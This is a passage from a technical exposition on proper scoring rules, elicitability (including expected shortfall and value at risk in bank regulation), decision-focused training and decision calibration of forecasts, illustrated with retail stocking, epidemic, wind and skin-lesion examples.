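Gopalan, Okoroafor and colleagues (2024), in *Omnipredictors for regression and the approximate rank of convex functions*, give the example of a retailer who must choose how much of an item to stock. The retailer buys t units at a wholesale price c and sells them at a price of 1. If demand is y, the loss is

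c·t − min(t, y).

If the retailer already has t units, one more costs c and sells only if demand exceeds t, so it is worth buying as long as the probability of that is greater than c. The retailer should therefore stop at the stock level that demand exceeds with probability c, which is the (1 − c) quantile. At a wholesale price of 0.2, the retailer should stock the 80th percentile of demand, and at a price of 0.6, the 40th.

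If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the expected profits are as follows.

| Stock | Profit when c = 0.2 | Profit when c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (40th percentile) | 24 | 8 |
| 50 (mean) | 27.5 | 7.5 |
| 80 (80th percentile) | 32 | 0 |

Stocking the mean is wrong at both prices, and stocking the right amount for the low price leaves no profit at the high price. The retailer also can't work out the right stock from a published mean without already knowing the shape of the distribution around it. If demand in another store were spread evenly between 40 and 60, the mean would still be 50, but the 80th percentile would be 56 instead of 80.

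Compared with perfect foresight, the retailer loses c on every unsold unit and 1 − c on every missed sale. This is the quantile loss with α = 1 − c, so a developer who knows the price can train on the retailer's own loss. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, show more generally that when a resource costs C per unit and each unit of unmet need causes a loss L, the best quantity is the 1 − C/L quantile of need, which is the threshold rule applied to one unit at a time.

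If a model reports the 80th percentile, that number is the best action for users with a cost-loss ratio of 0.2, but users with other ratios would be mistaken to treat it as theirs. A retailer whose wholesale price can take any value from day to day needs every quantile, and all the quantiles together are the full distribution.

### Quantities that no loss can elicit

Some useful quantities are not elicitable, meaning that they have no strictly consistent scoring function. A simple test, which Gneiting traces to work by Kent Osband in 1985, identifies many of them. Suppose that two distributions have the same value of a functional, and a coin toss decides which one produces the outcome. If the functional is elicitable, the mixture must also have that value, a property called convex level sets.

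The expected score under the mixture is the average of the expected scores under the two distributions, so a report that is best under both distributions is also best under the mixture.

The mean passes this test, since mixing two distributions with a mean of 50 gives another with a mean of 50. Variance fails it, because an outcome certain to be 0 and an outcome certain to be 10 both have a variance of 0, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives a variance of 25. Any loss that made 0 the best report in both certain cases would also make 0 a best report for the coin toss.

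The remedy is to ask for more than one number. Variance is the mean of y² minus the square of the mean of y, and both means are elicitable. A model with two outputs can learn both means from squared error, and the user can calculate the variance from them. Fissler and Ziegel (2020), in *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts*, describe the pair of mean and variance as elicitable for this reason, even though variance alone is not. They also study the average of the outcomes between two quantiles, which is less sensitive to extreme values. This average is elicitable together with both quantiles, but not with only one of them.

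### Tail losses and bank capital

Bank regulation depends on expected shortfall, which fails the test. Value at risk is a quantile of a bank's trading loss. At the 97.5% level, it is the loss that the bank exceeds on only 2.5% of days, and it doesn't measure how large the losses are on those days. Expected shortfall does, because it is the average loss over the worst 2.5% of days.

Expected shortfall fails because two portfolios can have the same expected shortfall while a random choice between them has a different one. For example, one portfolio is certain to lose 10, and another loses 20 with a probability of 1.25% and otherwise loses nothing. Both have an expected shortfall of 10, because in the second portfolio half of the worst 2.5% of cases lose 20 and the other half lose nothing. If a fair coin flip determines which portfolio is held, a quarter of the worst 2.5% of cases lose 20 and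 the rest lose 10, so the expected shortfall is 12.5.

Once the value at risk is known, however, expected shortfall is just the mean loss in the cases beyond it, and means are elicitable. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) calls this property conditional elicitability. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, go further and give a family of scoring functions that are strictly consistent for the two numbers together. One member of the larger family in later work is easy to follow. Let y be the loss, v the reported value at risk and s the reported expected shortfall, and define

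T = v + max(y − v, 0)/0.025.

The expected value of T is lowest when v is the true value at risk, and that lowest value is the expected shortfall. The joint score is

exp(−s)·(T − s − 1).

Because exp(−s) is positive for every s, the forecaster minimizes the expected score by choosing the v that minimizes the expected value of T. With this v, the expected score is lowest when s equals the expected shortfall. A model can be trained this way only if it outputs both v and s.

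As with the mean, the family has many members, and different members may rank imperfect models differently. Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, found little guidance on which member to use. They favor those with no separate term for value at risk, such as the one above, because bank rules emphasize expected shortfall.

The Basel Committee, in which banking supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, uses both quantities. Its *Internal models approach* sets capital for trading risk by expected shortfall at the 97.5% level, but the Committee has banks check their models against value at risk. A bank counts the days in the past year on which its loss exceeded the 99% value at risk, regardless of by how much. This should happen two or three times in 250 trading days. Up to four such days leave the capital multiplier at 1.5. Five raise it to 1.7, and ten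 or more raise it to 2, in which case the bank may also lose permission to use its model.

It is still possible to test expected shortfall despite this mismatch. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) proposes testing value at risk at several levels at once, which tests expected shortfall indirectly because expected shortfall is the average of the values at risk beyond its level. Fissler and colleagues accept that elicitability is irrelevant to testing whether a model's estimates are correct, but it matters when a supervisor wants to know which of two models is better.

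Fissler and colleagues simulated returns that vary around a mean that changes daily. One model used each day's mean, while the other used only the long-run distribution of returns. When the bank had the better model, conventional and comparative tests both passed it in roughly nine runs out of ten. When the supervisor's standard model was the better one, the conventional tests still tended to accept the bank's model, because it was correct given the little information it used. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain every day is correct in the same way if it rains on 30% of days. The researchers suggest that supervisors could require a bank to show that its model beats the standard one on a joint score, as drug companies must show that a new medicine works.

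### How many numbers serve a family of losses

A short list of numbers might be enough for the retailer if one number is too few and a full distribution is hard for a model to produce. Gopalan and colleagues look for the shortest list that lets every user whose loss belongs to a given family choose a nearly optimal action. Each entry is the expected value of some bounded function of the outcome, such as y² or an indicator that y exceeds a half. They call the list a set of sufficient statistics for that family of losses.

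Which quantities are enough depends heavily on the family of losses. For squared error, the means of y and y² are enough. For losses (y − t)^p with even powers p up to some limit, the moments of y up to that limit are enough. If the outcome is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the loss can be any function that changes by at most as much as the outcome does, the developer can divide the range into intervals of width ε and report the probability of each. Every user can then estimate the expected loss of each action to within about ε. This takes about 1/ε numbers, and no method can do substantially better.

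Many practical losses, including the retailer's, are also convex in the outcome, meaning that for a fixed action, the graph of the loss never bends downward. Gopalan and colleagues prove that about ε^(−2/3) numbers are then enough, apart from logarithmic factors, and that no shorter list is enough. At a tolerance of 0.001, this rate gives 100 numbers instead of 1,000.

The proof builds convex losses from hinges, much as proper losses can be built from threshold losses. A hinge at k is zero for outcomes up to k and rises with slope one after that. If the outcome is demand for a product, the hinge's expected value is the expected unmet demand at a shop stocking k units. Any convex loss with a slope between −1 and 1 equals, to within the tolerance, a straight line plus hinges whose weights add up to at most 2. Knowing the expected value of every hinge on a grid of 1,000 points would therefore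 serve every user.

To shorten the list, the developer keeps only every tenth hinge. Each missing hinge differs from a nearby kept one by a sum of at most ten steps, each multiplied by 1/1,000. A step is 0 before some grid point and 1 beyond it. Errors of 0.1 in each step therefore change the sum by at most 0.001. A technique from high-dimensional geometry can approximate all 1,000 steps to within 0.1 using about 1/0.1² = 100 numbers, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

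Those factors are large enough to cancel the tenfold saving. The proved upper bound includes the cube of log(1/ε), which is over 300 at a tolerance of 0.001. The theorem describes how the list must grow as the tolerance shrinks, but it doesn't guarantee that 100 numbers are enough in practice. Some of the numbers would also mean nothing to a shopkeeper, who would need software to turn them into a stock level.

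The lower bound may matter more to a developer. It applies even to losses as simple as the absolute error |y − t| for different values of t, so even users with these losses need a longer list to get more accuracy. A longer list also increases the running time of the omniprediction algorithms that Gopalan and colleagues build on it.

### Fixed quantiles in epidemic forecasting

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts from many research teams, asked for 23 quantiles. For each state and day, a team submitted the 1st, 2.5th, 97.5th and 99th percentiles of new hospital admissions, along with every fifth percentile from the 5th to the 95th. By the retailer's rule, a hospital that can buy supplies at a fifth of the cost of running short can use the 80th percentile. But if supplies cost only 0.002 times as much as running short, the hospital needs the 99.8th percentile, which is not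 on the list.

Forecasters usually judge such submissions by the weighted interval score, which combines the quantile losses at all the levels and approximates the CRPS. Gerding and colleagues point out that its designers chose the weights for that approximation, not to suit any public-health decision. They compared it with a score based on one such decision, in which an official divides K units of a scarce resource, such as ventilators, among the states to minimize the total expected unmet need.

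Moving a unit from one state to another helps if the second is more likely to need it. At the best allocation, the probability of running short is therefore the same everywhere, so each state receives the same quantile of its own forecast. The quantile level is the one that makes the allocations add up to K. The allocation score is the resulting unmet need, minus the part that perfect foresight could not have avoided.

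In one of their examples, two places have exponentially distributed needs with means of 1 and 4, and the best division of 10 units sends 2 to the first and 8 to the second. If the actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10, 2 units of need go unmet. Perfect foresight would have left 1 unmet, so the score is the difference, 1. The official's allocation depends on how the two places compare, so a forecast with both means doubled would lead to the same allocation and get the same score, though its quantile losses would differ.

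Gerding and colleagues applied both scores to two-week-ahead forecasts from the Omicron wave of winter 2021–22, with a hypothetical supply of 15,000 units. On January 3, 2022, the JHUAPL-Bucky model had the second-best weighted interval score of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Allocating supplies using its forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select had the best allocation score because, although it forecast too few admissions overall, it came closer to the right proportions. Its avoidable unmet need was 669 units, compared with 1,358 for JHUAPL-Bucky.

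Over 13 weeks the two rankings were much more alike, and the same four models ranked highest under both scores. A simple rule that divided the supply in proportion to population left an average of 464 units of avoidable unmet need. The hub's main ensemble, which averaged the teams' quantiles, reduced this to 389, but no individual model beat the simple rule.

These figures come from a hypothetical decision in which every new admission counts as one unit of need. The teams did not know they would be scored this way. They had submitted only quantiles, so Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest of each distribution to find the level that the allocation required. Gerding and colleagues acknowledge that scoring forecasts by a rule chosen afterwards is improper, which is also Gneiting's objection. They suggest that a hub could announce the allocation score in advance and ask teams to submit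 allocations for stated amounts of supply. That would help officials who face this decision, but they doubt that any single score could suit all of a hub's users.

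## Aiming the training loss at the decisions users are expected to face

A developer who cannot know users' exact losses may still know something about them. For example, a health service might be confident that its clinics start treatment at risks between 10% and 30%. A model with limited capacity and data has to trade accuracy in some predictions for accuracy in others, so the developer can use this knowledge to try to make the model accurate where accuracy affects decisions. The knowledge would be useless if the model could report the true probabilities.

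### Three groups and two reports

Suppose patients fall into three equal-sized groups with true risks of 5%, 30% and 60%, and the model can output only two values. It has to merge two neighboring groups and report their average risk.

| | Merge the lower two | Merge the upper two |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 17.5%, 17.5%, 60% | 5%, 45%, 45% |
| Excess Brier loss | 0.0104 | 0.0150 |
| Excess logarithmic loss | 0.039 | 0.031 |
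| Regret of a user with threshold 20% | 0.10 on the middle group | 0 |
| Regret of a user with threshold 50% | 0 | 0.10 on the top group |

The first merger's predictions are off by 12.5 percentage points for two of the three groups, so its excess Brier loss is ⅔ × 0.125². The second merger's are off by 15 points for two groups, so a developer who minimizes the Brier loss chooses the first. A user with a threshold of 20% then sees a prediction of 17.5% for the middle group and does nothing, although the true risk is 30%. The regret is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 in units of the avoidable loss. The second merger would avoid this error, but a user with a threshold of 50% would then see 45% for the top group and do nothing, with a regret of 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10.

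Both models are calibrated, so calibration can't be used to choose between them. Half of the patients with a report of 17.5% have a risk of 5% and the other half have a risk of 30%, so the report is right on average. The second merger has the lower logarithmic loss, because this loss gives more weight to users with low thresholds.

The first merger harms only users with thresholds between 5% and 30%, and the second harms only those with thresholds between 30% and 60%. If the developer starts from the Brier loss and puts more weight on thresholds below 30%, the second merger becomes better once that weight is more than 0.15²/0.125² = 1.44 times the weight on thresholds above 30%. A model needs a third value to serve both kinds of user, and an omnipredictor can output one even when its benchmark class contains only two-valued models.

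### Choosing weights over thresholds

Every proper loss for a yes-or-no outcome is a weighted sum of threshold losses, so the developer can choose the weights and add up the weighted threshold losses to get the training loss. Multiplying the Brier loss by a weight that depends on the predicted probability does not work, because the result is generally not proper.

The weights can be based on expert judgment. Flores and colleagues note that experts can rarely name an exact cost ratio but can often give plausible bounds. One existing measure uses a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which favors thresholds near one half. Another proposal uses a skewed distribution such as Beta(2, 8), with its peak at a threshold that an expert names. Flores and colleagues object that the location of the peak depends on the scale. Beta(2, 8) peaks at 12.5% when plotted against probability and at 20% when plotted against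 log-odds, so a "most likely" threshold doesn't determine which distribution to use. The expert would also have to say how widely thresholds vary, and it is easier to ask for a lower and an upper limit.

A developer may also have several plausible distributions of thresholds and no idea how to combine them. Sharma (2026), in *Budgeted Proper Loss Design for Uncertain Decision Thresholds*, finds the best weights for this case, given a minimum weight on every threshold and a fixed total. The aim is to make a multiplier C as small as possible, where

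average regret ≤ C × excess training loss

for every distribution on the list. C is the largest ratio, at any threshold, between a distribution's density and the loss's weight. The total has to be fixed because doubling a loss would halve C without changing the trained model.

The solution takes the highest density at each threshold, scales the resulting curve down, and raises any part that falls below the minimum weight. Suppose one possible group of users has thresholds spread evenly below 50%, a density of 2, and another has thresholds spread evenly above 75%, a density of 4. The weight must be at least 1 everywhere and total 2. The Brier loss has a weight of 2 everywhere, so C = 4/2 = 2. Adding the average of the two densities to the minimum weight gives C = 4/3. The best weights are 1.75 below 50%, 1 between 50% and 75%, and 3.5 above 75%, which give C = 8/7.

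A smaller multiplier does not guarantee lower regret, because the excess loss it multiplies also changes with the weights. Sharma tested this on simulated data with three overlapping distributions of thresholds, for which the best weights reduced the multiplier C from 1.755 under the Brier loss to 1.223. Sharma then trained logistic models on 1,500 cases in each of 20 runs. When the model could match the true probabilities, logarithmic loss had the lowest average regret under the least favorable distribution, at 0.00027, compared with 0.00030 for the new loss and 0.00032 for the Brier loss. When the model could not match them, the new loss and the Brier loss tied at 0.0170, and the logarithmic loss had 0.0177. The 30% smaller multiplier thus brought no measurable benefit over the Brier loss, at least for this simple model.

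### Emphasizing extreme outcomes

When the outcome is a number, such as wind speed, the developer can also weight the levels that matter. The threshold-weighted CRPS adds up Brier losses only over levels above some value τ, rather than over all of them:

∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz, over z from τ upward.

This loss is still proper because it is a sum of proper losses. It no longer depends on how the forecast spreads probability below τ, only on the total probability the forecast puts there.

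Multiplying an ordinary score by a larger number on days when the outcome was extreme makes the score improper. If a storm has a 10% chance and storm days count ten times as much as other days, the forecaster's best report is 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%, rather than 10%. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024), in *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, tried a weighting of this kind on British wind forecasts. On days with extreme winds, the resulting model had a 26% better CRPS than one trained in the ordinary way. Over all days, its Brier score for whether extreme winds would occur was 18% worse, because it predicted them far too often.

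Wessel and colleagues then trained on the threshold-weighted CRPS instead. Their model turns 18 simulations of the weather two days ahead into a bell-shaped distribution of wind speed at each of 124 stations, using a few adjustable parameters. Setting the threshold at the local 80th percentile of wind speed improved the score for winds above it by about 0.8%, and setting it at the 90th percentile improved the corresponding score by about 1.3%. But with the 90th percentile threshold, the CRPS over all wind speeds was 3.64% worse. When the ordinary CRPS was added back with a twentieth of the weight, the CRPS over all wind speeds was only 1.58% worse, and nearly all of the improvement for strong winds remained. The method also needed a lot of data, and training on individual stations brought little benefit.

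*Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025) found a harsher trade-off in the Netherlands. A linear model trained only on levels above 12 meters per second did much better than the ordinary version above 15 meters per second, but its Brier score at moderate speeds was up to about 50% worse. A neural network with carefully chosen loss weights did better above 12 meters per second and was not noticeably worse below it.

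This may be because the network had spare capacity, like a model that can give each of the three patient groups its own value. But the weights in its training loss were also much milder, rising by only about 60% between calm air and 20 meters per second, and the same weights barely changed the linear model's forecasts. At speeds above 17 meters per second, the linear model trained only on strong winds still performed best.

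### Training on the user's own objective

If the developer knows a user's loss function, they can train the model on it directly, a method called decision-focused training. For each past case, the model makes a forecast, a solver finds the best action given that forecast, and the training loss is the user's loss from that action given the actual outcome. The training algorithm then calculates how a small change in the forecast would have changed the action and hence the loss, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

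*A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) explains that decision-focused training, unlike ordinary training, gives special weight to small errors that change the chosen action, but has to solve an optimization problem repeatedly. This is slow when the decision is a delivery route or a work schedule.

A user's induced loss is proper but rarely strictly proper, so training on it alone can leave large errors uncorrected. For the user with a threshold of 20%, a model that reports 0% for the lowest-risk group of patients and 21% for the other two achieves the lowest possible expected loss, even though the highest-risk group's true risk is 60%.

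Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, repair this by mixing in a strictly proper loss:

(1 − w) × energy score + w × decision loss, with w below 1.

The energy score equals the CRPS when the outcome is a single number. The true distribution minimizes the expected value of both terms and is the only minimizer of the first, so it is the only minimizer of their sum. If the model cannot represent the true distribution, training still involves trade-offs, and w affects them.

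In one of their tests, a North Sea wind farm must promise a share a of its full output six hours ahead. Its cost is −a plus five times the square of any shortfall. Turbines shut down in very strong winds, so output can drop from its maximum to zero. If this happens with probability q and output is otherwise at its maximum, the expected cost is −a + 5qa². The best promise is then 1/(10q), or full output if q is at most 10%. Reporting 3% when the true probability is 8% is therefore harmless, but reporting 8% when it is 20% leads the operator to promise twice as much as it should. When the best promise is full output, a small change in the forecast does not change the promise, so the decision loss gives no training signal and the model learns only from the energy score.

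Raeth and Ludwig compared training with w = 0.9 to training on the energy score alone. When the observed wind exceeded 20 meters per second, using w = 0.9 improved the energy score by 12% and the decision loss by 11%, and shrank the gap between predicted and actual costs by 22%. Forecasts became slightly worse at speeds where turbines run at full output. Averaged over all cases, the decision loss hardly changed.

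The average is the fairer test, because selecting cases by the observed wind favors any model that gives more probability to storms, as it did in the British experiment. The energy score over all cases improved, so the change was not merely a shift toward storms, but the operator's average cost stayed about the same. A second type of model gave a consistent improvement in strong winds only when the penalty for a shortfall was twice as high.

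In a test on frost protection in Berlin, the average decision loss again barely changed as w increased, while the energy score got worse. The gap between predicted and actual costs narrowed, by about 15% in the best setting. Frost occurred in a quarter of the cases, so the ordinary score probably already gave it enough weight. When w was above 0.5, some forecasts bunched around the freezing point. In a simulation with w = 1, the model still led to roughly the right actions, but its distribution degenerated.

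The same reasoning covers a fixed penalty for predicting the wrong class, the loss of a user for whom all mistakes are equally bad. Ahmadian (2026) shows in *Minimal Superior Penalties* that adding such a penalty to the Brier or logarithmic loss keeps it strictly proper, as long as a fixed rule breaks ties. When Ahmadian used these scores to choose between versions of a classifier, larger penalties seemed to lead to better choices on problems with ten classes, but the differences could not be distinguished from noise. The pattern did not appear on a problem with 47 classes.

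### Learning the weights from past results

Sometimes a developer has records of how users' decisions turned out but no formula for their losses. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, learn a suitable score from such records. A small neural network stretches some parts of the outcome scale and compresses others, while preserving the order of values. The method transforms both the forecast and the outcome this way, computes the CRPS on the new scale, and applies a linear formula to the result. The score gives more weight to the stretched parts of the scale and remains proper.

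They tested the method on a simulated seafood distributor that decides each month how much tuna to buy. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are opposite, to measure how well each score's ranking of the test cases matched the ranking by profit. Tau averaged 0.15 for the ordinary CRPS and 0.73 for the learned score. The average error in estimating profit fell from 2.18 to 0.64 million euros, but this comparison overstates the improvement, because the ordinary CRPS scores forecasts of demand and does not estimate profit.

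The learned score cannot reproduce the distributor's loss exactly, because the best purchase depends on one quantile of demand, as it did for the retailer, while a CRPS with positive weights depends on the whole distribution. Raeth and Ludwig object to all fixed weights because the part of the forecast that matters can change from case to case. Shahroudi and colleagues warn that the learned score may not carry over to new cases if the training records are unrepresentative. They suggest using it as a training loss but have so far used it only to evaluate models.

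### Estimating first and optimizing afterwards

Training on the decision can also waste information. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to fit a model with a few parameters. The first estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood, which amounts to minimizing the logarithmic loss, and then chooses the best action for the fitted model. The second, integrated training, picks the parameters whose actions would have had the lowest decision loss on the past data. The paper measures regret against the best action under the true distribution.

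If some setting of the parameters matches the truth, the regret of both methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of past cases. Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under standard smoothness conditions, estimating first is no more likely than integrated training to exceed any given amount of regret. Near the best action, regret is roughly a quadratic function of the errors in the parameters, and by the Cramér–Rao bound, maximum likelihood has the smallest such errors when samples are large.

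If no setting of the parameters matches the truth, the ranking of the two methods reverses. Both may then have some regret that more data cannot remove. For integrated training, this remaining regret is the lowest that any setting can achieve, so estimating first can only match it or do worse.

The example of the retailer who buys at 0.6 and sells at 1 illustrates both results. The retailer assumes that demand follows an exponential distribution and must estimate its mean, m. Under this assumption, the best stock is m·ln(1/0.6), or about 0.51m. Maximum likelihood sets m to the average of past demand. Integrated training chooses m so that the stock equals the 40th percentile of past demand. For large n, the expected regrets are approximately as follows.

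| True demand | Estimate first | Integrated training |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential with mean 50 | 3.9/n | 10/n |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 100 | 1.05 + 1.1/n | 12/n |

In the first row the assumption is correct, and integrated training has about two and a half times the regret of estimating first, because it uses the data only to locate one percentile. In the second row the assumption is wrong. Estimating first leads to a stock of about 26 instead of 40, and more data does not correct this. Integrated training still has the higher regret until there are about ten past cases, after which it is the better method.

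The theorems apply only to large samples, and they imply that the ranking of the two methods reverses as soon as the model is wrong by any amount. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, derive finite-sample bounds in which the change is gradual. They find that large regrets are less likely with integrated training when the model is clearly wrong, and less likely with estimating first when it is nearly right. The better choice therefore depends on how wrong the model is relative to the amount of data. In Sharma's simulation, likewise, the logarithmic loss did best when the model was correct and worst when it was not.

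These results apply most clearly to small models. The assumptions in the basic version of the 2023 theorem imply that the model has no more parameters than the decision has components, which rules out large neural networks.

### Users outside the assumed weights

The retailer's example also shows how integrated training can harm a user the developer didn't have in mind. When demand is spread evenly from 0 to 100, integrated training for the wholesale price of 0.6 sets the mean to about 78, although the true mean is 50. This error is deliberate, because it brings the stock to 40. But a second retailer who pays 0.2 and uses the same model would stock 126 units, which is more than the maximum demand. That retailer's expected profit would be about 24.8, compared with 32 at the best stock of 80. The model fitted by maximum likelihood would have led the second retailer to stock 80.5, very close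 to the best amount.

A minimum weight on every threshold limits this kind of damage. If the minimum is m, Sharma shows that a user with any fixed threshold has a regret against the truth of at most

√(2 × excess training loss / m).

With an excess loss of 0.005, the limit is 0.07 for the Brier loss (m = 2) and 0.10 for a loss whose minimum weight is 1. The second loss can put more weight on the expected users, but its guarantee for everyone else is weaker. There is no such guarantee when the minimum weight is zero, as in the threshold-weighted CRPS, which puts no weight on values below the cut-off. In the British wind experiment, models trained with higher cut-offs generally lost more accuracy at lower wind speeds.

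Another option is to keep two models and average their distributions. Wessel and colleagues gave 60% of the weight to the ordinary wind model and 40% to the one trained on strong winds. The average retained much of the improvement for strong winds and avoided most of the decline in performance elsewhere. A forecaster can change the weights later without retraining either model. Raeth and Ludwig's method, by contrast, needs a separate model for each decision-maker, so it cannot help users unknown to the developer.

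Users cannot easily tell from the reports which decisions a developer had in mind. Both two-valued models of the patients would pass a calibration check, including the one that leads a user with a 20% threshold to leave the middle group untreated. A developer who weights the loss should therefore publish the weights, or at least the range of thresholds and outcomes that the weights emphasize.

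## Calibrating reports to the decisions made with them

A developer can also keep the training loss unchanged and correct the finished model's reports. Calibrating them is practical with two outcomes, but with many outcomes it soon takes more data than anyone has. A model that gives probabilities for seven skin diseases in steps of 10% can issue 8,008 different reports, and the developer would need enough patients with each one to check it. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed correcting only the errors that lead a user to choose the wrong action or misjudge the loss from an action.

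Some calibration errors neither lead to wrong decisions nor bias predictions of how those decisions will turn out. Suppose a clinic treats patients whose risk of a disease is above 50%. A model reports a risk of 10% for half of the untreated patients and 30% for the other half, but the disease occurs in 20% of each group. Both reports are miscalibrated, but the clinic is still right to leave all these patients untreated. The reports also average 20%, so the clinic correctly predicts how many of these patients will have the disease.

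Other errors give users a wrong estimate of their losses without changing what they do. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives an example in which a forecaster predicts a 40% chance of rain on half of all days and a 60% chance on the rest, but it rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the predicted chance is above 50%, and loses 1 whenever that choice is wrong, could not make better decisions with these forecasts. But this person expects to be wrong on 40% of days and is wrong on only 20%.

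### The two promises of decision calibration

A decision rule δ turns each report p into an action. Let y be the actual outcome and ŷ an imaginary one, drawn at random from the reported probabilities. A model is decision calibrated for a family of losses if

E[ℓ(δ(p), ŷ)] = E[ℓ(δ(p), y)]

for every loss ℓ in the family and every rule δ that is the best response for some loss in the family with the same set of actions. The left side is the average loss a user can calculate from the reports alone, and the right side is the average loss the user will actually suffer. The loss and the rule may belong to different users.

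If δ is the user's own rule, the equation promises an accurate estimate of the user's own average loss. Zhao and colleagues stress this because a hospital may learn its patients' true outcomes late or never. The second promise is that a user would not gain by adopting the rule of anyone else in the family:

actual loss with own rule = calculated loss with own rule ≤ calculated loss with the other rule = actual loss with the other rule.

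Both equalities follow from decision calibration. The inequality holds because the user's rule picks the action with the lowest calculated loss for every report. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the equivalent guarantees of full calibration "no surprises" and "no regrets".

A developer may know roughly how many actions users have without knowing their losses. The family then contains every loss with K actions, and the definition becomes simpler. For a fixed action, a loss assigns a number to each outcome. Calculated and actual losses agree for every possible assignment only if the average report equals the outcome frequencies among the cases where the user takes that action. Any one of these users could replace each report with the average of all the reports that lead to the same action. The user would then have at most K different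 reports, all calibrated, and would take the same actions as before.

Both guarantees hold on average over all cases and do not cover an individual patient, or a rule that uses the patient's age as well as the report. Like ordinary calibration, decision calibration does not ensure accuracy, so the developer has to check that separately. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) adds that best-responding to a decision-calibrated forecast is also the safest policy in the worst case, and that a single forecast can make this true for several known decision problems at once.

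### Which users older kinds of calibration cover

Zhao and colleagues show that three older kinds of calibration amount to decision calibration for particular families of users.

| Kind | Requirement | Users covered |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | When the most likely outcome has probability β, it occurs with frequency β | Those who either name an outcome or say "I don't know" at a fixed cost |
| Classwise | When any single outcome has probability β, it occurs with frequency β | Those who only need to know whether one particular outcome will occur, and may abstain |
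| Distribution | Cases with the same full list of probabilities have outcome frequencies that match the list | Everyone |

When the outcome is yes or no, decision calibration for all users who decide by a threshold is the same as ordinary calibration, as *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) also proves. Decision calibration is therefore mainly useful when there are three or more outcomes.

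A clinic that treats several kinds of skin cancer the same way falls outside the first two families. In this invented example, a model issues each of four reports equally often. Each cell gives the reported percentage, then the actual one.

| Group | Melanoma | Carcinoma | Mole | Wart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 15 | 10 / 15 | 30 / 20 | 50 / 50 |
| B | 10 / 5 | 30 / 25 | 30 / 40 | 30 / 30 |
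| C | 30 / 25 | 10 / 5 | 30 / 40 | 30 / 30 |
| D | 30 / 35 | 30 / 35 | 30 / 20 | 10 / 10 |

Each column is calibrated by itself. Melanoma, for instance, occurs in 15% of group A and 5% of group B, which averages to the reported 10%. But a clinic that treats patients with a total cancer risk above 25% will leave group A untreated, because its reported risk is 20% when the actual risk is 30%.

### Correcting the reports step by step

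The algorithm of Zhao and colleagues takes any trained model and a set of cases with known outcomes.

1. Find the division of the reports into K action regions with the largest total error. A region's error is the average difference between outcomes and reports there, multiplied by the region's share of cases.
2. Add each region's average difference to every report in that region.
3. Repeat until no division has a total error above a tolerance ε.

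A user's expected loss from each action is a weighted sum of the reported probabilities, so the boundaries between action regions are straight. Finding the worst division is therefore much like fitting a linear classifier.

In the skin example with two actions, four divisions tie for worst, and one of them separates group A from the other three groups. In group A, the algorithm raises the reported probability of each cancer by 5 percentage points and lowers that of moles by 10, which makes the report exactly right. In the other groups, each cancer is on average 1.7 points less common than reported, so the algorithm lowers both reported probabilities by that amount. The clinic now sees a cancer risk of 30% in group A and treats those patients. But the reported cancer risk in group D has dropped from 60% to 57%, although the actual risk is 70%, so the algorithm has to continue.

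The algorithm eventually stops because each round reduces the model's squared error by the average squared size of the shifts, which is at least ε² as long as the total error is above ε. The squared error, summed over outcomes, starts at no more than 2, so 2/ε² rounds are enough if the averages are exact. Zhao and colleagues state a looser limit, of order K/ε². When the algorithm estimates the averages from a sample, the squared error can rise slightly, though less with more data.

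Calibrating to decisions needs less data than full calibration only because the averages are allowed to differ by a tolerance. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, a model whose averages matched exactly on both sides of every straight boundary would have to be fully calibrated. With a tolerance, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and outcomes.

Searching over sharp boundaries is hard for a computer, so in practice the algorithm lets each report belong partly to every region and searches by gradient descent. These soft regions correspond to users who usually choose the best action but sometimes choose one that is nearly as good. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes such users in order to extend the method to numerical outcomes and to losses like those of a risk-averse investor, for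 whom losing twice as much money is more than twice as bad. For users who always choose the best action, the paper proves that even checking whether a model is calibrated to their decisions can require an unlimited amount of data.

### Tests on skin lesions and photographs

Zhao and colleagues tested the method in 2021 on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images with seven diagnoses. Their classifier was about 90% accurate. They simulated 500 users with three actions each, drew every value in the users' loss functions from a normal distribution, and compared each user's predicted loss with their actual loss.

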